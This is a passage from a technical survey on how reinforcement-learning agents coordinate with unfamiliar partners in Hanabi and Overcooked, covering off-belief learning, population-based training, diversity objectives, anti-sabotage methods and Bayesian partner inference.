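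The cancellation isn't quite exact in Hanabi. A hint must point to at least one card, so a random player can give ten different hints to a hand with five colours and five ranks, but only four to a hand with two of each. Each possible hint is more likely in the second case, so receiving it suggests that the hand is less varied. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this effect in simulated games with a partner who hinted at random, and it was very small. The cards that players chose failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted.

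### One hint at levels 1 and 2

Suppose the red stack has reached 1. The discard pile holds the other two red 1s, a red 3 and a red 4. Every other stack has reached at least 2, and nobody has seen the second 2 of any of those colours. Bob draws a red 2, which he could play. It is his only red card and his only 2, and Alice holds no red cards or 2s. She can tell him "red" or "2".

If she says "red", his card could be any of five: two 2s, a 3, a 4 or a 5. Only the 2s are playable, so the chance that his card is playable is 40 per cent. If she says "2", his card could be any of six, and only the two red ones are playable, so the chance is 33 per cent. "Red" is therefore the better first hint.

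At **level 1**, Bob reads nothing into Alice's choice. A 60 per cent risk of losing a life is too high, so he waits. Alice expects this, and on her next turn she says "2". Bob then plays the card, and the team has used two hint tokens on it.

**Level 2.** Bob asks when a level-1 Alice would say "red". Suppose she does so 30 per cent of the time when his card is a red 2, and 5 per cent of the time when it is a red 3, 4 or 5, since she has less reason to spend a token on a card that he can't use yet. These two figures are invented. The chance that the card is playable is now

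$$\frac{2 \times 0.30}{2 \times 0.30 + 3 \times 0.05} = 0.80.$$

Bob can play it at once and save a token. Alice expects a level-2 Bob to do this, so she will say "red" more often for playable cards and avoid it for cards he would play by mistake. If the figures change to 50 and 2 per cent, a level-3 Bob can be 94 per cent sure the card is playable.

"Red" now means "play this card", as it might after self-play. Here the meaning comes from Alice's reason for preferring "red" to "2", which is the same in every run, whereas in self-play it arises by accident. Hu and colleagues found that their higher-level agents' conventions arose from this kind of reason. Level-1 agents name the colour first in some situations and the rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to give the partner a playable card, and level-2 agents learn to interpret that choice.

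Off-belief learning resembles a theory of language called rational speech acts, which also starts with a listener who takes words literally. Suppose a red 1, a red 2 and a blue 1 are on the table. A literal listener who hears "red" gives each red card a chance of 1/2. A speaker who wants the red 2 would rather say "2", which fits only one card. If she chooses each word in proportion to its chance of success, she says "2" two thirds of the time and "red" one third. A speaker who wants the red 1 has no perfect word, so she says "red" half the time and "1" the other half. A listener who knows this and hears "red" gives the red 1 a probability of

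$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6.$$

The rational speech acts framework mostly explains single remarks. Off-belief learning builds a similar series of speakers and listeners for long games in which the players must also act and plan ahead.

### Measuring how meanings grow

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the chance that each card an agent played would fail, based only on the hints the agent had received and the cards it could see. They compared these chances with how often the cards actually failed in 1,000 games at each level, played by the agents that Hu and colleagues had released.

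| Level | Failures that literal information predicts | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier, but those cards failed less often than the ones level-1 agents played. The difference between the columns shows that the partner's choice of hints carried extra information. It doesn't prove that the two players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce this difference.

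Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, traced most of the growth to the kind of hint in the example. Cards whose colour the partner had just named made up 18 per cent of an agent's plays at level 1 and 40 per cent at level 5. Based on the literal information, 41 per cent of these level-5 plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8 per cent did.

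### Training with imagined hands

The calculation that works for Cat and Dog is impossible in Hanabi, which has far too many histories. Nor can an agent learn efficiently by letting $\pi_0$ play until some point and then taking over, because random players hardly ever reach the positions that good players face. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the exact beliefs with a neural network:

1. They play many games with $\pi_0$ and train a belief network to predict a player's hand from what that player has observed, one card at a time from oldest to newest.
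2. The new agent, $\pi_1$, plays games with a copy of itself. At each turn, the belief network suggests a hand that the agent might be holding if $\pi_0$ had made all the earlier moves.
3. The program puts this imagined hand into a copy of the game, makes the agent's move there, and lets the partner reply as $\pi_1$ would.
4. The agent learns from the rewards in the imagined game and from the estimated value of its next position there. The real game only supplies the next situation to learn from.

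If the agent learned from the real rewards instead, it could learn to associate a partner's red hints with playable cards, and private codes would form again. In the imagined game, the hand comes from the belief network, so it is unrelated to what the partner was trying to signal. Giving an ordinary self-play agent the grounded beliefs as an extra input doesn't prevent private codes, because agents can still build conventions on top of those beliefs.

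The designer needs a simulator that can start from any imagined position, which k-level reasoning doesn't require.

### What the agents scored

Hu and colleagues trained each method five separate times on two-player Hanabi and also tested the agents with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that points out playable cards by their rank. Color Bot prefers colour hints because its designers rewarded them early in its training. Clone Bot learned to copy human moves from 240,954 games on Board Game Arena, and scores 21.01 when paired with itself.

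| Method | Own partner | Strangers | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score of 20.92 shows how far players can get without conventions. Level-1 agents had fully identified more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For another 28 per cent, they knew only the rank, usually when a card of that rank was safe whatever its colour. They use up hint tokens quickly, so late in the game they sometimes risk a spare life by playing an unknown card.

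Other-Play did slightly better than level 1 with partners from its own training method, but 5 points worse with the imitation of human players.

From level 2 to level 4, the agents improved with Color Bot and got slightly worse with Rank Bot. The method had led them towards using colour hints to mark playable cards. This style follows from the rules and the random starting policy, but it still works less well with a partner that favours rank hints. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is expected, since Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents.

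Cui and colleagues' best k-level agent scored 16.59 when playing with an imitation of human players, which they called the best result so far. They list off-belief learning at 16.00 with the imitation, but Hu and colleagues originally reported 16.76, and by that figure the two methods are about equal.

With three players, level-4 agents averaged 23.02 in teams drawn from three different runs, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. The gap was much smaller with the three-player Clone Bot, where level-4 agents scored 13.88 and Other-Play scored 12.18.

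### When players move at the same time

The uniqueness theorem applies only to games in which players take turns. In the button game, both players press at once, so there are no past moves to interpret. Off-belief learning is then the same as self-play, and can settle on A in one run and B in another.

Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an order and hiding the first move from the second player, who then assumes the first player moved at random. This makes the result unique, but not necessarily good. In the lever game, the second player again ranks the odd lever last and picks one of the other nine at random. The first player expects this and does the same, so they score 0.11 on average instead of the 0.9 they could have scored. In some games, changing the order also changes the policy, so the designers would have to agree on the order too.

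### When the beliefs are wrong

Real training is noisier than the theorem assumes, and errors at each level carry over to the next. In Cat and Dog, Hu and colleagues' higher-level agents began to differ between runs because some situations rarely came up in training. In Hanabi, the gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with strangers grew from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4.

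The belief network is a weak point because it is trained on games between $\pi_0$ players but has to predict hands in games between $\pi_1$ players. At level 1, it has been trained only on random games, which end early with scores near zero, and must then handle full-length games that score about 20 points. It may produce hands that contradict the hints.

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trains the belief network on positions that $\pi_1$ players reach, while still teaching it what to believe about $\pi_0$ players. In half of the practice games, the new policy $\pi_1$ makes the real moves. At each turn, the program draws a hand from the network's predictions and simulates one move by $\pi_0$ from there. The network then learns to predict the hand from what the player would have seen.

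To make the problem easier to see, the researchers cut the lives from three to two and removed the check that normally rejects impossible hands. The original network then produced a possible hand on about 83 per cent of turns, and level-1 agents scored 16.71 with unfamiliar partners. With the new training, the network produced a possible hand on over 99.5 per cent of turns, and the agents scored 21.15.

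The same paper also addresses the related problem that agents practise only with copies of themselves and then meet other partners. Cui and colleagues had each level also practise with the levels just above and below it. An ordinary agent would pick up its partners' private signals this way, but an off-belief agent doesn't, because it interprets every past move as if $\pi_0$ had made it. In standard Hanabi, the original method's score with unfamiliar partners reached a peak of 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. The new method scored 24.24, or 24.30 when the belief network also learned from the mixed games.

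Training on 3,200 recorded games from a specific partner also helped a little. It raised the score with the model that imitates human players from 16.19 to 16.64, and the agent caused the team to lose all its lives in 29 per cent fewer games. The researchers describe both techniques as approximations that don't converge to the exact solution.

### Meanings that no level discovers

Designers who use off-belief learning must also choose how many levels to train. Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels and found that the choice matters mainly at level 1. When a level-5 agent played a card straight after a level-1 partner had named its colour, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when both players were at level 5. The level-1 partner had meant only to identify the colour. These pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that the level-1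 agent scored with a copy of itself. Agents from levels 2 to 5 worked well together, with every combination averaging between 22.8 and 23.8.

Experienced human players use some signals that none of the levels learned. Fukushima and Puphal compared the agents with 425 games from hanab.live, whose community publishes and teaches its conventions. The clearest difference was the finesse, in which a hint about one card signals that a player should play a different one. In 193 cases, a person played a card that had received no hints, straight after a colour hint about another card. The expected failure rate from literal information alone was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of these plays failed. Level-5 agents rarely tried such plays, even though they averaged 24.16 points, compared with 18.52 in the human games.

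Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a method whose beliefs rest on a fixed earlier policy may be unable to express a hint such as the finesse. The method's definition doesn't rule it out, since agents at each level would understand a finesse if agents at the level below already used it. But agents at any level have no reason to use it first, because their partner would take the hint at face value and the team could lose a life. People solve this problem by teaching each other the finesse.

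People can also work out a new convention in the middle of a game. An off-belief agent can't, because its interpretation of past moves is fixed before the game begins. If a partner keeps pointing out cards that aren't playable, a person soon stops trusting those hints, but the agent keeps interpreting each one as if $\pi_0$ had given it. Hu and colleagues described this ability to adapt as a major feature of human coordination that their method doesn't capture.

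Several newer methods keep the levels but replace the random player at the bottom. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), level-0 agents each follow one fixed convention, and level-1 agents learn to adapt to several of them. The final agent trains with both kinds, so it practises with some partners who never change and others who adapt to it. *NestRL* (2026) builds a similar hierarchy for robots that work with people. It trains simulated humans to adapt to fixed robot policies, then trains the robot with those simulated humans.

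*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies levels of reasoning to language-model agents. Each agent assumes its partner reasons one step less deeply than it does, so two agents are more likely to coordinate when their depths differ by exactly one. The proposed agent therefore estimates its partner's depth and adjusts its own to fit.

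## Does training with many different partners help?

Off-belief agents interpret every partner's moves in the same fixed way. Population-based training instead lets an agent practise with many partners, in the hope that a new one will resemble some of them. The designer first builds a set of partner policies $\mathcal{P}$, then trains a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from it:

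$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right].$$

Training with many partners produces a best response to the whole set, which doesn't have to follow one fixed plan. If the agent's network has a memory, the agent can observe its partner for a few moves and then adapt to how that partner plays.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested whether Hanabi agents score higher with new partners who play like their training partners. They trained 30 agents with three self-play methods and tested all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner in the same situation. The correlation between this figure and the team's score was between 0.874 and 0.905, depending on the method. An agent should therefore benefit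 from training with a set of partners that includes some who play like those it will meet.

The easiest way to build a set of training partners is to run self-play several times with different random seeds, but this may produce too little variety. Separate runs of Rainbow, for example, learned nearly the same Hanabi strategy. All the runs also maximise the same reward, so none learns a slower way of playing that a person might prefer. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so self-play agents make only onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, an agent that has practised only with partners who make onion soup disrupts the plan.

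### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, added variety by keeping old versions of the partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different seed.
2. Save each agent regularly during training and keep three versions: the untrained one, the one that scores closest to half the final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners.
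3. Freeze the partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent, drawing a partner at random for each practice game.

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adjust to them. Strouse and colleagues compared this method with population play, in which 32 agents learn by playing with each other. Those agents tend to end up playing the same way, so they give each other little variety to learn from. The old versions of agents used in Fictitious Co-Play need no extra training because self-play already produces them.

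The researchers tested the new agent with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. One was a human proxy, an agent trained to copy recorded human moves. The table shows the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

| Practice partners | With human proxy | With self-play agents of mixed skill | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and old versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished and old versions, several network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
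| Finished versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished versions only, several network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the old versions cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. The number of seeds mattered much less, with scores of 8.4 soups for four seeds, 10.6 for 32, and 10.8 for 128 with the same proxy.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen with four different agents, and earned 10 cents for every soup. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with agents from self-play, population play or training with an imitation of human players. The Fictitious Co-Play teams also did at least as well as the others in each kitchen.

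The participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others, but the preference over the agent trained with the imitation was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$). That comparison was also weak, because the imitation had learned from only about half of 25 recorded games.

The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In kitchens with two pots, people used their favourite pot about 57 per cent of the time and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its favourite about 56 per cent of the time, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. People also stood still for much of the game, which agents from self-play and population play had not experienced in training. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

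### Conventions or unfamiliar states?

Strouse and colleagues included partners trained from different random seeds to vary the conventions, and earlier versions of those partners to vary the level of skill. The less skilled partners were essential. They stand in the way and leave things in odd places, so the agent learns to deal with situations that two experts would rarely create.

This fits *OvercookedV2*, where Gessler and colleagues closed much of the gap in the original Overcooked just by starting practice games from extra states. Much of the benefit of varied partners in Overcooked may therefore come from the states they create.

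The extra states barely helped when one cook had to signal the recipe to the other, so practice with clumsy partners may also help an agent less in Hanabi.

### Rewarding variety

A designer can reward the partners for being different instead of relying on chance to produce different conventions. Lupu and colleagues' trajectory diversity (2021) does this by comparing whole games. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes this reward as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the game records that different policies produce. The divergence is zero if all the policies produce the same games equally often, and highest if each record could have come from only one policy.

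Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy population-based training (2023) compares single moves. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give the reward at each step as

$$r_t + \alpha H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t)),$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of all the policies in the set and $H$ is its entropy, the measure of variety that Forkel and colleagues rewarded in single agents. Individual agents don't have to play randomly to earn this bonus. In the button game, suppose that one pair always presses A and another always presses B. Their average policy presses each button half the time, which earns the maximum bonus, and each pair still scores 1. Two pairs of coin-tossers would earn the same bonus but score only 1/2.

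Any-Play, which Lucas and Allen introduced in 2022, gives the training partner a random number that sets its style of play. The learning agent can't see the number and earns a bonus for identifying the partner's style. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that training with mathematically diverse teammates helped a Hanabi agent cooperate with AI partners it had never played with.

These bonuses can reward differences that don't matter. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that wiggles a finger at different moments instead of learning different ways to walk. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot also count as different, even if each could work well with the other's partner.

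Sarkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that has two possible rewards and in which two players can't see each other's moves. Many plans lead to the first reward, and players can work together even if they follow different plans from this group. Only one plan leads to the second reward, and it is incompatible with the others. A method that rewarded agents for making different moves usually filled the set of partners with plans for the first reward.

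A more direct method is to penalise a new agent for working well with the agents already in the set. To add a policy $\pi$ to a set $D$, the designer maximises

$$J(\pi, \pi) - \alpha \max_{\pi' \in D} J(\pi, \pi').$$

The first term is the agent's score with a copy of itself. The second is its score with the most compatible agent already in the set, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

In the lever game, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the set already contains an agent that pulls the first lever, which gives a reward of 1. Another agent that pulls it scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. An agent that pulls any of the other eight levers with a reward of 1 scores 1, so the new agent picks one of those. Once the set contains agents for all nine, the odd lever is the best choice, with a score of 0.9. In Overcooked, an agent that takes a new route to the same pot gets no extra score, because the existing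 agents can work with it. In Sarkar and colleagues' game, this penalty reliably led the second agent to the rare plan.

### Sabotage

An agent can also reduce its cross-play score by refusing to cooperate. Suppose a pair of cooks already in the set delivers ten soups per game, and a new pair learns a plan that delivers ten soups whether its cooks play with each other or with the existing pair. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new pair is worth $10 - 10 = 0$.

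Now suppose that the new pair adds a secret test. One cook puts a plate in a strange place and watches whether the partner picks it up. If the partner does, they carry on as before, but the test takes enough time that they deliver one soup fewer. If not, the first cook blocks the way to the plates and the team delivers nothing. The new pair is now worth $9 - 0 = 9$, although its way of cooking hasn't changed. Sarkar and colleagues call such a test a handshake and give the misplaced plate as an example; the numbers here are invented. Practising with this pair is of little use to a new agent, because at best it learns to pass a test that no human partner will set.

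The researchers found handshakes in a game where two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large loss. When they trained a second pair with only the cross-play penalty, a player stepped off the line in 16 per cent of the games that matched one player from each pair.

The proposed remedy, mixed-play, starts some practice games with a random number of moves by either the agent's own partner or an old one. The agent then finishes the game with its own partner for the normal reward. If a handshake fails, the agent can't tell whether sabotage will help or hurt its score. With a suitable weight on these games, no player stepped off the line and the new pair scored a perfect 2 with each other. When the weight was too high, 24 per cent of the new pair's games with the first pair followed exactly the same path as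 the first pair's own games.

Sarkar and colleagues combined the penalty and mixed-play in a method called CoMeDi. They used it to generate eight conventions for Overcooked and then trained one agent on all of them. Twenty-five people played with this agent and three others in the Coordination Ring, where cooks easily bump into each other.

| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
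| Expert human | 3.25 |
| Cross-play penalty without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Bonus for different moves | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

The researchers also checked which of the eight conventions each person's play most often resembled. For 20 of the 25 people, it was the first, which is ordinary self-play. Three people mostly matched the eighth convention and two the third, but nobody followed a single convention throughout. The self-play agent still scored lowest, which suggests that much of CoMeDi's advantage came from coping when people departed from a familiar convention.

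### Preventing sabotage in Hanabi

A saboteur in Hanabi can end the game by deliberately wasting the team's lives. Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, uses the imagined hands of off-belief learning to remove the incentive. It starts with a finished agent, the repulser, and trains a new agent to play differently. At every turn, the program does one of two things:

- With probability $\lambda$, it imagines a hand as if the repulser had made all the earlier moves. The repulser then replies to the new agent's move, and the reward counts as negative.
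- Otherwise, it imagines a hand as off-belief learning would. A copy of the new agent replies, and the reward counts as positive.

The new agent can't tell from the history which of these will happen. Suppose, as a simplified example, that wasting a life costs one point with either partner. On average, sabotage is then worth

$$\lambda(+1) + (1 - \lambda)(-1) = 2\lambda - 1,$$

which is negative if $\lambda$ is below 1/2. A signal that gains a point with a copy and loses one with the repulser is worth $\lambda + (1 - \lambda) = 1$. The agent is therefore better off with a convention that the repulser really misunderstands.

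Cui and colleagues report that the method produced several strong agents with different styles and no private colour codes. They released the agents publicly, intending them mainly as a more varied set of test partners. The method doesn't work in Overcooked because, as Sarkar and colleagues point out, both cooks see everything, so there is no hidden state to reimagine.

### A rule for reasonable partners

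Mixed-play doesn't always prevent sabotage either. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested CoMeDi in Overcooked's Cramped Room. Its agents scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with each other's. The cross-play score was low because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing a dish, not because they had learned different strategies.

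Lauffer and colleagues propose that every agent should be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out a cook who always blocks the plates, because blocking is not the best choice with any partner, but allows a cook who always walks anticlockwise, because that works well with a partner who does the same.

To enforce the rule, the researchers give each agent its own helper and train the agent only to score well with that helper. The helper changes its behaviour so that what the agent learns from it serves the designer's goal, such as making two agents incompatible. The designer discards the helpers after training.

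With this rule, agents in the Cramped Room scored 240 both with their own partners and with each other's. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if their training rewards sabotage.

The same approach can find partners that a self-play agent can't handle. One self-play agent in the Cramped Room relied on both cooks circling clockwise. When the researchers searched for a reasonable partner that would do badly with it, they found one that circled anticlockwise, and the team's score fell from 240 to 4.6. An agent can learn to work with cooks who circle either way, but ordinary self-play may never require it to.

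### Generated partners, varied kitchens and blocked states

A designer can also generate partners instead of training each one separately. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does this with a method called GAMMA, which trains a network on recorded games. The network learns to describe each player's style with a short list of numbers and to play in that style. Choosing new numbers gives a new partner, whose style may fall between the recorded ones.

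Such a network can only learn differences that appear in its data. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied games in which players see only what is near them. Much of what partners do then happens out of view, so different partners look alike and the generated partners become less varied. The researchers trained the network on the combined views of both players, and taught the main agent to estimate where its hidden partner was and what it would do. On an open layout, their agent scored an average of 249 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 163 for GAMMA and 142 for Fictitious Co-Play. On one of the other three layouts, the scores were too close to separate the methods.

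Cross-Environment Cooperation, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an agent by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens instead of with many partners. A habit such as always using the left-hand pot is little use when the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else, so the agent has to learn more general rules of cooperation. The designer must be able to generate new versions of the task, and training takes much longer. Kang and colleagues gave this method 3 billion training steps, compared with 30 million for most of the other methods they tested.

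Their own method, State-Blocked Coordination, creates variety within one kitchen by penalising partners for approaching a chosen state. If the state involves standing in a corridor, for example, the partner has to find another route. The program repeats three steps:

1. Pick a state from earlier games to block.
2. Train a blocked agent with copies of itself, taking away more points the closer it gets to that state. One network learns to handle all the blocked states, so the designer doesn't need a separate network for each.
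3. Train the main agent in the normal game, with either a copy of itself or the blocked agent as its partner. The main agent isn't told which state is blocked.

Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the program estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually chooses the most damaging blocks less often.

Kang and colleagues first tried this in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. With four goals, there are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to assign the agents. Fictitious Co-Play trained with partners from ten seeds, so it had expert partners for at most ten of these assignments. It averaged 236 with partners it hadn't trained with, compared with 77 for self-play and 957 for State-Blocked Coordination. All the methods scored above 940 with their own partners.

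In Overcooked, the researchers paired agents from different runs of the same method:

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
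| State-Blocked Coordination | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Without the blocked partners, the new method's score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. When the main agent practised only with blocked partners and never with a copy of itself, it scored 69.

Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, with agents from seven methods in five kitchens. They weren't told which method had produced their partner. Teams with State-Blocked Coordination agents had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per soup delivered. People also rated these agents highest for teamwork.

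The method's lead over older ones may partly reflect how Kang and colleagues trained each one. They tuned their own method separately for each kitchen. Their version of Fictitious Co-Play had 30 partners and 30 million training steps, while Strouse and colleagues used 96 partners and a billion steps.

Even self-play results vary between studies. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents scored about 200 with their own partners in both Kang and colleagues' experiment and Gessler and colleagues'. With unfamiliar partners, they scored 10 in the first and 138 in the second. Starting games from extra states, without adding new partners, raised the 138 to 193, above the 160 for State-Blocked Coordination. The two studies may differ in other ways, but a method that far outperforms one self-play baseline may not far outperform another.

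### Covering the conventions of Hanabi

A representative set of partners is much harder to build for Hanabi. A single colour code has 120 versions, so 32 partners could cover at most about a quarter of them, and agents differ in many other conventions too. An agent that can learn to recognise patterns doesn't need to meet every combination, but it needs enough examples to learn from.

Memory also limits the number of training partners. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested five-player Hanabi on a server with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory. Trajectory diversity and maximum-entropy training could each fit only one partner, so neither provided any variety.

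Hui and colleagues' method, ScaPT, simulates all the partners with one shared network and gives each partner a small module that chooses its moves. When one module makes a move, ScaPT lowers the other modules' estimates of that move's value, which keeps the modules different. Without this step, the modules soon all made the same choices, and the main agent did worse with unfamiliar partners. On the same server, ScaPT's best average score with agents from other runs was 11.07, compared with 5.13 for maximum-entropy training and 4.17 for trajectory diversity.

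The researchers then gave all three methods the shared network, so that each could use larger sets. They tested the agents in five-player Hanabi with 40 agents from ordinary self-play methods:

| Partners in the set | Trajectory diversity | Maximum-entropy population | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

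All three methods improved with up to eight training partners and got worse with fifteen. Hui and colleagues do not settle on a reason. They trained every model for the same number of rounds, so agents with fifteen partners may have had too little practice with each.

Scores were higher with two players and five partners in the set. ScaPT averaged 20.77 with agents from other runs and 15.95 with the 40 self-play agents, about the same as maximum-entropy training (20.09 and 15.64). Off-belief learning scored 23.80 with agents from other runs but only 3.80 with the self-play agents.

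Hui and colleagues take the low score as evidence that off-belief agents can't genuinely cooperate with strangers. But self-play agents often use private codes that human players wouldn't know either, and off-belief agents had scored about 16 with an agent that imitates human players. The result is better evidence that practice with varied partners helps an agent cope with private codes, which off-belief learning was not designed to interpret.

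Yu and colleagues found a cheaper way to vary a Hanabi agent's practice, with no set of partners. Near the end of self-play training, they replaced the partner's chosen move with a random one a fifth of the time. This raised the average score with strangers for all three self-play methods they tried:

| Self-play method | Same method, before | Same method, after | Other methods, before | Other methods, after |
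|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 13.55 | 15.72 | 12.39 | 13.25 |
| Value-decomposition networks | 7.70 | 11.38 | 9.97 | 12.14 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 14.12 | 14.70 | 11.32 | 13.19 |

Random moves make the partner less predictable but don't introduce a new convention. The gains suggest that some failures in Hanabi also come from relying too heavily on one partner's habits.

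Training with many partners seems to take more compute than necessary in two-player Hanabi if the goal is only to cooperate with agents from other runs of the same method. Forkel and colleagues changed one training setting, and their self-play agents scored 24.45 on that test, nearly 4 points more than ScaPT.

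## Can an agent learn its partner's conventions during play?

Training with many partners prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners in general. During play, the agent can also learn a particular partner's conventions from that partner's moves and adjust to them.

### Working out the partner's type

The classic approach in ad hoc teamwork treats this as a problem of inference. The agent starts with a list of possible partner types, each with a rule that predicts how such a partner would move. It then watches the partner and updates the probability of each type. Mirsky and colleagues call Bayes' rule the dominant way to do this, and designers commonly start with all types equally likely. After the partner makes a move $a$,

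$$P(\text{type} \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \text{type})\,P(\text{type}).$$

Suppose Ana plays Hanabi with Ben, who follows one of two conventions. Under the first, a hint about a single card means "play it", and Ben plays the card with probability 0.9. Under the second, the hint means "keep it", and he plays the card with probability 0.2. Ana points out a card and Ben plays it. The probability that he follows the first convention rises from 0.5 to

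$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

If he also plays the next card she points out, it rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.95.

Ana may have to act before she is sure what Ben's hint means. If he points out one of her cards and she plays it when he meant "keep it", the team can lose one of its three lives. Suppose the team has 14 points and one life left. Under the official rules, playing the card gains 1 point if Ben meant "play it" and loses all 14 if he didn't. Ignoring later turns, Ana should play it only if she is more than 14/15, or 93 per cent, sure. Seeing Ben play one hinted card leaves her only 82 per cent sure, so she needs to have seen him play two.

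### Learning from past teammates

A new partner may not exactly match any type on the list. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced PLASTIC in *Making Friends on the Fly*, a method that looks for the closest match among teammates the agent has met before. One version learns to predict each past teammate's moves, then plans its own by simulating the past teammates most likely to match the current ones. The other learns a separate policy for each past team and uses the policy for the team most like the current one.

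Bayes' rule is too strict for approximate matches. If a type gives a move zero probability and the partner makes that move, the type's probability drops to zero for good, even if it predicted every other move correctly. PLASTIC uses a gentler update:

$$P(\text{type} \mid a) \propto \big(1 - \eta\,(1 - P(a \mid \text{type}))\big)\,P(\text{type}),$$

where $\eta$ is at most 0.5. Even at that maximum, the first card Ben plays would raise the probability of "play it" only to 0.61, compared with 0.82 under Bayes' rule. The agent is less likely to discard a good match after one surprise, but it learns more slowly.

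Barrett and colleagues first tested PLASTIC in a game where four predators surround a moving prey on a grid. Students had written the other three predators for a course that didn't mention ad hoc teamwork. The PLASTIC agent had only four hand-written models, none made for these teammates. Its teams caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the fourth predator behaved like the other three.

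In simulated robot football, the agent joined one of seven teams, most of them entrants in the 2013 RoboCup competition. It had already learned a policy for each team, but nobody told it which team it had joined. After five short attacks, it ranked the right team first 90 per cent of the time. A second agent chose among the same policies by trial and error, based on how often its team scored. With one teammate, it needed about 1,750 attacks to match a single policy trained on all seven teams. The first agent could learn from its teammates' movements after every action, while the second got only one result per attack, and that result depended heavily on luck.

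### Identifying a Hanabi partner

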